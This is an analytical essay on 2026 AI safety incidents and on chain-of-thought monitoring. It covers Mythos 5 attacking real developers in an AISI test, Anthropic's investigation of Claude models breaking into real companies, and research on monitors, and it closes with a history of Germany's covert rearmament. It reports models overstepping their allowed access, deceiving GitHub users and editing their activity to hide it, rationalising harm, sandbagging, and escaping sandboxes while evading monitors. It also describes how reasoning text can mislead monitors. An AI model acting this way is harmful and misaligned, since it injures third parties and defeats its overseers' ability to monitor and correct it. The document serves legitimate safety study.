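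The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Tor could hide AISI's address from GitHub, but AISI could still see that one of its own machines was using Tor. The attempt at secrecy drew attention, as the blank cargo manifests on Soviet ships bound for Cuba had.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, besides the maintainer, another GitHub user publicly called the code malicious. A member of the public, possibly the same person, opened it in an isolated environment for examining dangerous code. These people stopped the attack from succeeding, but AISI learned of it from its own alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

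Once AISI knew about the attack, it learned most of the details from the transcripts. Staff searched all 122 runs with automated tools and had experts read what the tools found. In its reasoning text, the agent considered whether its surroundings were real, and at one point it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In August, AISI said it could not yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

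The agents also left notes where anyone could read them. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents taking the same test could use it, then added instructions for working together. Later agents found these notes and reused the accounts. AISI had given each run its own sandbox, but every run could reach the same public website. As in the OpenAI incident, agents had to write down whatever they wanted to share, and here they wrote it on a site that neither they nor AISI owned.

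### An attempt to look harmless

When the GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing. It then replaced the harmful part with a new version and publicly claimed to have corrected a mistake. It edited its earlier activity on the site to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

This is clearer deception of people than anything Wijk and colleagues found among the OpenAI agents, whose tricks were mostly meant to fool an imagined grader. But the agent was hiding from the people who could reject its code, and AISI does not describe any attempt to hide from AISI itself. Investigators could reconstruct the GitHub edits, among other acts, from the run's transcript.

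After its investigation, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It found no lasting harm. AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour by the time iTnews reported on the incident.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October AISI published a follow-up alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations had rerun the model to find out why it attacked.

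*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments, which used simulated copies of the original test. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far. Agents on long tasks often work from such summaries because the full transcript becomes too long to read at once. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful, and compared the results to see whether its answers matched its conduct.

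Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to say that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test, but according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attacks. In its reasoning, the model often gave invalid grounds for treating the people as simulated, but it never gave a faulty argument that a target was real.

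Anthropic replayed the transcript of the original run from a point just before the attack, and Mythos 5 went ahead 83 percent of the time. When the researchers edited the model's own notes to warn that it might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. In replays that began once the attack was under way, the model stopped only 2 percent of the time, or 5 percent if the researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the agent was treating the plan as settled in its own progress notes.

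The fall to 13 percent in Anthropic's results seems to contradict AISI's finding that a warning made no difference. Timing may explain this, because AISI's summary described what the model had already done, so the model may have treated the attack as already under way. The wording also differed, because AISI stated a fact about the target while Anthropic warned about harm.

Other models also showed the problem, though Mythos 5 was the worst tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of Anthropic's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from several companies. In September, AISI had also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

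Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain it, or the newer models may have realised that they were in a test, in which case the improvement might not appear outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Otherwise a model could discredit the evidence against itself with a poor excuse.

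### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. It tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

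In August it found a fourth incident. All four had happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to quit, and then broke into an outsider's machine | Its budget ran out |
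| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and copied data about its users | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Its time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down, and while looking for it the model broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

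Outsiders noticed part of the Mythos 5 incident. The model had posted its package to a public software registry, whose security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. But removing the package did not reveal who had made it, and Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own transcripts.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

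Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose the incidents, so it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs in its first search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. The CIA's surviving MKULTRA papers were found in much the same way.

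Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Claude then read those and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

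Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search. A search that caught half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. But people could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts, which at ten minutes each would take one full-time reader more than 700 years. Anthropic therefore had to rely on Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, which is uncomfortable given the evidence that models sometimes protect other agents.

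### Questioning a paused copy

An investigator can cut a transcript off at any point, add a question from a human, and run the model to see how it answers. This doesn't affect the original run, and the investigator can ask the same question at hundreds of points. A detective can only ask a suspect what he was thinking afterwards, when the suspect already knows how things turned out.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in its run of 1,881 actions whether what it was doing might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model decided to publish the malicious package, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that it might. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real kept accumulating during this time, so the model's answers moved in the wrong direction.

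The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note the operators would not see, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. Anthropic suggests the model plays down such concerns when talking to humans, but does not consider the effect large. The researchers did read the "private" answers, and deceptive tests like this are a reason for Forethought's proposed honesty policy.

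When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When questioned, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

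Other models conceded more readily when questioned. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but in 75 percent of its answers it said it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover them.

This method's main weakness is that a model's answers change with the wording of the question. "What's going on?" often produces a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A model may also lack accurate information about why it acted, so even an honest answer could be wrong.

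### A second opinion from a fresh copy

Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had seen nothing else from it. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times (after about 1 percent of its actions). After 72 percent of its actions it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and after the other 27 percent it did not address whether the system was real.

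Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence but that its situation biased its interpretation. That is probably right, though the comparison exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each piece was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation, at least at first. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 78 percentage points, particularly since the model held its view for well over a thousand actions.

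The internal research model was less one-sided. During a long period of testing whether the internet was real, it read 31 percent of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66 percent for a fresh copy. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also used resampling to test what the harmful acts depended on. Its researchers changed something the model had read just before each act, and another AI judged whether the model still went ahead. In the longer replays, a Claude model also simulated the computers the agent was dealing with.

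| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the network was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were allowed, just before the act | It stopped in 90% of replays |
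| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Records showing that the company was real | It used the company's site in 67% of replays, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It used the site in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never used the site |

The two models therefore had different faults. Opus 4.7 took permission into account but did not check whether it had it. Ambiguous evidence changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. Even after the plain statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to publish its package in 22 percent of replays. The fading effect of the reminder is the same momentum Anthropic later found in the AISI transcript.

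In July Anthropic had cited the internal research model as an encouraging case because it stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. But when the researchers resampled the model's actions from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether each further set of ten actions would carry an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping. If so, the model would have about an 82 percent chance of stopping within 300 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, as with copies that share a disposition, it might continue indefinitely.

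When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it always stopped. In another replay, they gave it a way to quit without penalty, and when they started from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it always quit within four turns. An impossible task with no way to quit seems to have been a large part of the cause.

In these replays, an edited transcript may look artificial, and the invented responses may not match what real computers would have returned. The model also starts from a history that contains its own bad behaviour, which may push it toward more. Anthropic trusts differences between versions of a replay more than the exact percentages, because an AI judge that is too strict or too lenient would affect both versions alike.

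### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic used two tools to search them for beliefs that Mythos 5 had not written down. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

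When the model was calling its environment simulated, the template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, slightly more than the 8.2 percent in a matched control. The text itself contained no such doubts. The autoencoder indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated.

This is weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic gives no matched control for the 19 percent, so it is hard to tell how many of those signals were false. Some of the descriptions may also only summarise the text. For example, the tool described certain answers as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was openly arguing that it could continue. Anthropic puts more trust in the chain of thought and the answers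 to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In its July report, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It said the models had wrongly but "arguably reasonably" believed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that the models repeatedly stated it.

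In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, though some of the model's answers contradicted each other and so could not all have been honest.

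Anthropic could also look for a cause in the model's training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits, for example by admitting that a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on tests of conduct, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It later went back to a saved point midway through training and continued with more of these exercises. The new version averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out, though it has not found a single root cause.

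Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning included the false claim that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. By contrast, it would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which detect sandbox escapes and block them as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

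### Whether Claude hid anything from Anthropic

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, work with other agents or escape oversight in any of the four incidents. In AISI's case, the same model edited its public activity on GitHub to look harmless, but there a maintainer and another user were challenging it. Nobody challenged it while it worked in Anthropic's tests, so it had less reason to cover anything up. Together, the two cases suggest that the model will deceive people who stand in the way of its task, but they give no clear sign that it hides from the people running it.

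The finding rests mostly on Anthropic's records and its own reading of them. METR's investigation, initially planned for eight weeks with an option to extend, is meant to provide an outside check. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators, and by October Anthropic had given METR researchers the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant who welcomed this access but doubted that six people could audit such a company. METR had not published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

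## Reading a model's chain of thought

Much of what investigators learned about the incidents of July 2026 came from text the models wrote before they acted. No state program left a record like this. Captain Lohmann's bank had records of his payments, but not of his reasons for making them. Outsiders had to work out motives from purchases, orders and testimony, and sometimes got them wrong, as Wenkel did with Lohmann's film subsidies.

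Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking a model's reasoning text for signs of misconduct, usually with another AI model. The method depends on models writing down what they are about to do, and the newest models do this less reliably than earlier ones.

### Why models write down their plans

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two reasons to expect plans to show up in the text.

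One reason is that models can't do some hard tasks without writing. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the ones below. Results from the top can return to the bottom only as the token the model has just written, which it then reads along with the rest of the text. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. People doing a long sum write down intermediate results for a similar reason.

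The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they could manage without it. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for the final answer, not for how the reasoning reads, so the reasoning can contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues note that models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

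Need is the more reliable of these reasons, because a model could drop a habit. But a model that has to write some of its reasoning doesn't have to write all of it, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the harmless part might appear while the incriminating part stays inside the model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between monitoring the steps a model took and monitoring why it gave an answer. An agent might need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for doing it.

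This limits how well the method can detect a treacherous turn. An AI that makes preparations has a lot to plan and probably has to write some of it down. One that only waits needs hardly any reasoning steps to decide to do its present task well, so its text may not reveal its intentions.

### Readable, complete and faithful text

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it, complete if it includes everything that mattered to the decision, and faithful if the steps it includes affected the decision in the way it describes.

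Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier and finds a note promising it a higher score for choosing Acme. It chooses Acme because of the note, after working out that nobody will compare prices. If it writes "The note favours Acme and nobody will check prices, so Acme", the text is readable, complete and faithful. "The note favours Acme, so Acme" is readable and faithful but incomplete. "Acme delivers faster, so Acme" is readable but unfaithful, because delivery had nothing to do with the choice. If the agent wrote every step in a private shorthand, the text could be complete and faithful but unreadable.

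An incomplete chain of thought can still be enough to catch an agent misbehaving. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore measures monitorability, which is more practical than faithfulness. It defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful without being a lie. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models that settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. In other cases, a model needs to produce the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe its actual calculation. A model may also deliberately disguise its reasoning.

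Chains of thought are also becoming harder to read. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would not have understood the originals.

### How often the text mentions what influenced the answer

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, including an answer favoured by a professor and an answer from leaked material. Of about 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

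| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of the 10,506 responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about 67 percent of these cases, compared with about 12 percent for someone who read the reasoning. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63 percent of the time.

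The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in its reasoning 93 percent of the time, but in none of its 819 answers. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, they said so in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8 percent of the time. When they used leaked or unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning 62.7 percent of the time. Young suspects these omissions are a side effect of training that rewards only the answer, rather than intentional deception.

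Keyword searches are crude and could err in either direction. They could miss a reference to the hint because, as Young points out, a model may use other words. They could also count references that aren't there, because the keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning about a science question. Some of the 10,506 responses may also have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. A model that made such a mistake would have had no reason to mention the hint, so the 11.8 percent may include responses that the hint didn't influence.

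An earlier experiment gave a much worse impression. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes this experiment and a later objection to it. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the text naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Young also reports that the choice of classifier alone can change a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. None of these percentages measures how often models in general hide their reasons.

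### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This is to be expected, since the monitor has more information, but the extra text can also contain excuses for the model's actions.

Exame reports a test in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check transcripts of violations by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated security work. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when given only the actions, and 51 percent when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's technical report on the model does not give the number of transcripts compared or a reason for the worse result. The two models are closely related, so the same arguments may work on both. AISI says its tests were less effective because OpenAI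 had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

Anthropic found something similar when one of its monitors caught far more of Mythos 5's actions after researchers removed the reasoning. In both cases, a fairly simple remedy may be for the developer to run one monitor on the actions alone and another on everything, and investigate if either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but the actions-only monitor would never receive an excuse in the reasoning that caused the other to miss something.

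### Signs that the text is becoming less informative

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how oversight of AI systems might fail. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They considered the chain of thought the most informative thing a monitor can currently read, but thought it was under serious threat. Monitoring actions gives a minimum level of protection, mainly against actions that are obviously harmful. Tools for reading a model's internal activations, like those Anthropic tried on Mythos 5, were not mature enough to replace reading the chain of thought.

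The experts disagreed about whether companies will switch to models that reason internally instead of in words. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says such a switch would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. In *Loss of Oversight*, a personal comment accompanying the report, Taylor (2026) described oversight at the time as "pretty decent" but worried that people might be playing "on easy-mode".

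That spring, OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could change their reasoning text on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word while solving a problem. A model that can't do this when asked would presumably find it hard to hide anything. The study covered 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks, and the models succeeded between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI called this good news, but the result did not last.

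GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of cases where the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The rate was 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text.

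Astra drew about half as many serious misconduct flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. This result is hard to interpret on its own, because a model whose reasoning reveals less might draw fewer flags without behaving any better.

In December, AISI published its own measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best earlier model had reached problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

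The argument that hard tasks force a model to write still holds for transformers, but this result shows that they can now do much harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. If planning is similar to competition mathematics, a model may now be able to silently form a plan that would take a clever person half an hour. Planning may be different, though, because a plan has to deal with facts that the agent discovers along the way.

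AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, overseers who can no longer read a model's reasoning will have to rely more on its actions, and in this test actions were a less reliable sign of an escape than they had been with earlier models.

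Recent models are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning.

### Why better models write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined what makes a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. It used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes.

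Silent reasoning improves with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, a score that falls as predictions improve. Models with lower perplexity did more silent reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. A model's control over the text of its chain of thought can increase with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and with training on text written by other models. The spring study had found that training after pretraining reduced this control, so either the newer training methods work differently or the effect depends on the model.

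OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It also called its two measures imperfect. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reported that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Looping is one design change that worries researchers. A looped model passes its numbers through the same layers several times before writing a token, which gives it more steps of silent reasoning. Press reports say that GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested openly available looped models on eight tasks and found that on most of them, more looping hardly changed how much the models wrote. Developers therefore can't tell from the length of the text how much silent reasoning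 a model is doing.

Developers can also accidentally make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If they punish a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing down its intentions while continuing to act on them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that badly specified rewards, which reinforce something other than what the developer wants, have a similar effect. It also lists cases where developers mistakenly included the reasoning text in what they graded. Even training that grades only the answer may affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

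### Whether developers can keep it readable

The pessimists point to pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that improving a model's perplexity consistently increases what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Every leading company is trying to improve its models' perplexity, because almost every other ability improves with it. If the relationship holds, chains of thought will provide less evidence even if nobody trains a model to hide anything.

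Others think training can repair much of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning text helps to predict its own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose training had made their reasoning less monitorable. Developers had trained one to be brief, another against a monitor, and the third on data that included made-up documents. Monitoring improved for all three.

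This is good evidence that some losses are reversible, but it doesn't answer the point about pretraining. The extra stage makes the text more informative about the output, but a model with better pretraining may still be able to do more without the text. The extra stage may also do little about an AI that only waits, because such an AI produces ordinary, helpful work, which ordinary, helpful reasoning would predict very well.

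Companies could also use more computing power to keep a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run, which matters to a company answering millions of requests. Korbak and colleagues suggested another expensive option, which is to go back to an earlier saved version of the model if monitorability falls during training. A company that did either of these while its competitors did not would give them an advantage.

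Publishing measurements might make it easier for companies to act together. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test monitorability and report the results with each new model, and in April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's tests for others to use. Davies and Bearman propose five regular disclosures:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant facts about the model's design
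- how readable the reasoning is
- how it scores on several tests of faithfulness
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitors
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the actions

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this, and that none had published it all.

Most customers can't read a model's raw chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what companies offered in May, found that OpenAI showed customers only summaries, and that Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out by default. Companies withhold it partly because of the risk that competitors will train their own models on it. Korbak and colleagues also warned that if everyone could read the reasoning, a company embarrassed by something in it might train the model to make it look nicer. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to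 groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies.

OpenAI did what Korbak and colleagues had asked of developers when it reported a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, and it was widely criticised. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written that request. But OpenAI released the model despite the decrease it had disclosed. Later in September it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond what users authorised and misreported its actions. Two decisions are limited evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI is more likely to cancel a release over misconduct it can see than over a reduced ability to see it.

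Pachocki now proposes going further than disclosure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's perplexity scores so that developers could use the measure in shared safety standards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they reach a specific monitoring goal, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects that AI could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that its help with safety research will keep up.

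## Persuading a population: Germany after 1933, and an actor that need not

A model that reasons silently may leave no text to read, but a government preparing for war needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and has to tell them something. Germany rearmed under this constraint from 1933 to 1939. At first it hid its weapons, and when there were too many to hide, it announced them but concealed their purpose.

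### Money that appeared in no budget

Hitler gave his commanders a fairly clear idea of his aims at the dinner of 3 February 1933 and warned them about France. According to *Die gesamte politische Macht*, an article on the South Tyrolean news site STOL, 25 to 30 people attended, and Hitler talked for about two and a half hours about abolishing democracy, rearming and going to war.

Buying the weapons openly would have alerted other countries, so the government paid for many of them with Mefo bills. These were state-guaranteed promises of payment in the name of a metallurgical research company that existed only on paper. An arms maker could take its bill to any German bank, which could pass it on to the Reichsbank, the central bank. PHDN's *23 Nov. 45* (1945), a transcript of the Nuremberg trial, records the prosecution's description of the scheme. The company had a nominal capital of 1 million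 Reichsmarks, but its bills totaled 12 billion by April 1938. They appeared neither in the budget nor in the Reichsbank's published statements.

Hjalmar Schacht developed the scheme and was president of the Reichsbank, so he had power over both the hidden debts and the statements that left them out. Captain Lohmann didn't have that advantage with the navy's secret funds, because his lenders kept their own papers. Schacht also drew on money in the Reichsbank that belonged to foreigners and to political opponents of the regime.

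The bills probably hid the size of the program better than its existence. Bank clerks and factory managers across Germany handled them, and many must have guessed that the state was buying weapons, but a single bill didn't show how much it was spending in total.

Germany disguised its air force as civilian aviation. Pilots trained in air sports clubs and at the national airline, and manufacturers presented bombers as transport planes. Lohmann had used a similar disguise for his test aircraft. The disguise could work only on a small scale, because an airline needs a limited number of planes.

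### Why the weapons came into the open

Arms spending rose from 1 percent of Germany's economic output in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, according to History Revealed's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, so the share grew by an average of about 80 percent a year. Mefo bills paid for about half of weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler with Reichsbank President Hjalmar Schacht (May 5, 1934)*, but they could not keep up with the growth in spending. The 12 billion Reichsmarks in bills covered less than a fifth of Hitler's whole peacetime program, which cost more than 60 billion. The Nuremberg prosecutors said the government stopped issuing the bills in April 1938 because it no longer saw a need to conceal how far rearmament had gone.

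Soldiers were even harder to hide than money. A government can put a factory's invoice through a false account, but it can't call up an entire age group without telling every young man in it. In March 1935, Germany announced within a week that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles banned.

Hitler told the public that Germany was rearming to keep the peace. The political scientist John Mueller collected his statements about peace in the thirteen-page *Hitler on peace*. On 16 March 1935, the day Germany announced conscription, Hitler said that the country wanted only "the power to be able to safeguard peace". The next day he said, "The German people wants no war."

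Four years later, he described the announcement to officers as part of a plan. In *Hitler's Secret Speech to Military Commanders (February 10, 1939)*, he said Germany had first had to leave the League of Nations, then rearm without permission, and eventually take the "daring step" of declaring itself free of the restrictions. He had not known in 1933 when each step would come, and he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, a year earlier than he intended.

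Hitler had reason to present improvisation and luck as planning, since he was looking back on six years of success and wanted his generals' confidence. But notes from the 1933 dinner already mention rearmament and expansion, so he did not invent those aims afterwards.

Once Germany's rearmament was public, Hitler began to exaggerate it. Later in March 1935 he told the British foreign secretary that the German air force had caught up with Britain's, which was untrue. Looking weak had protected Germany while its rivals might still have ignored it, but now that they knew it was rearming, Germany was safer if they thought it was already too strong to stop.

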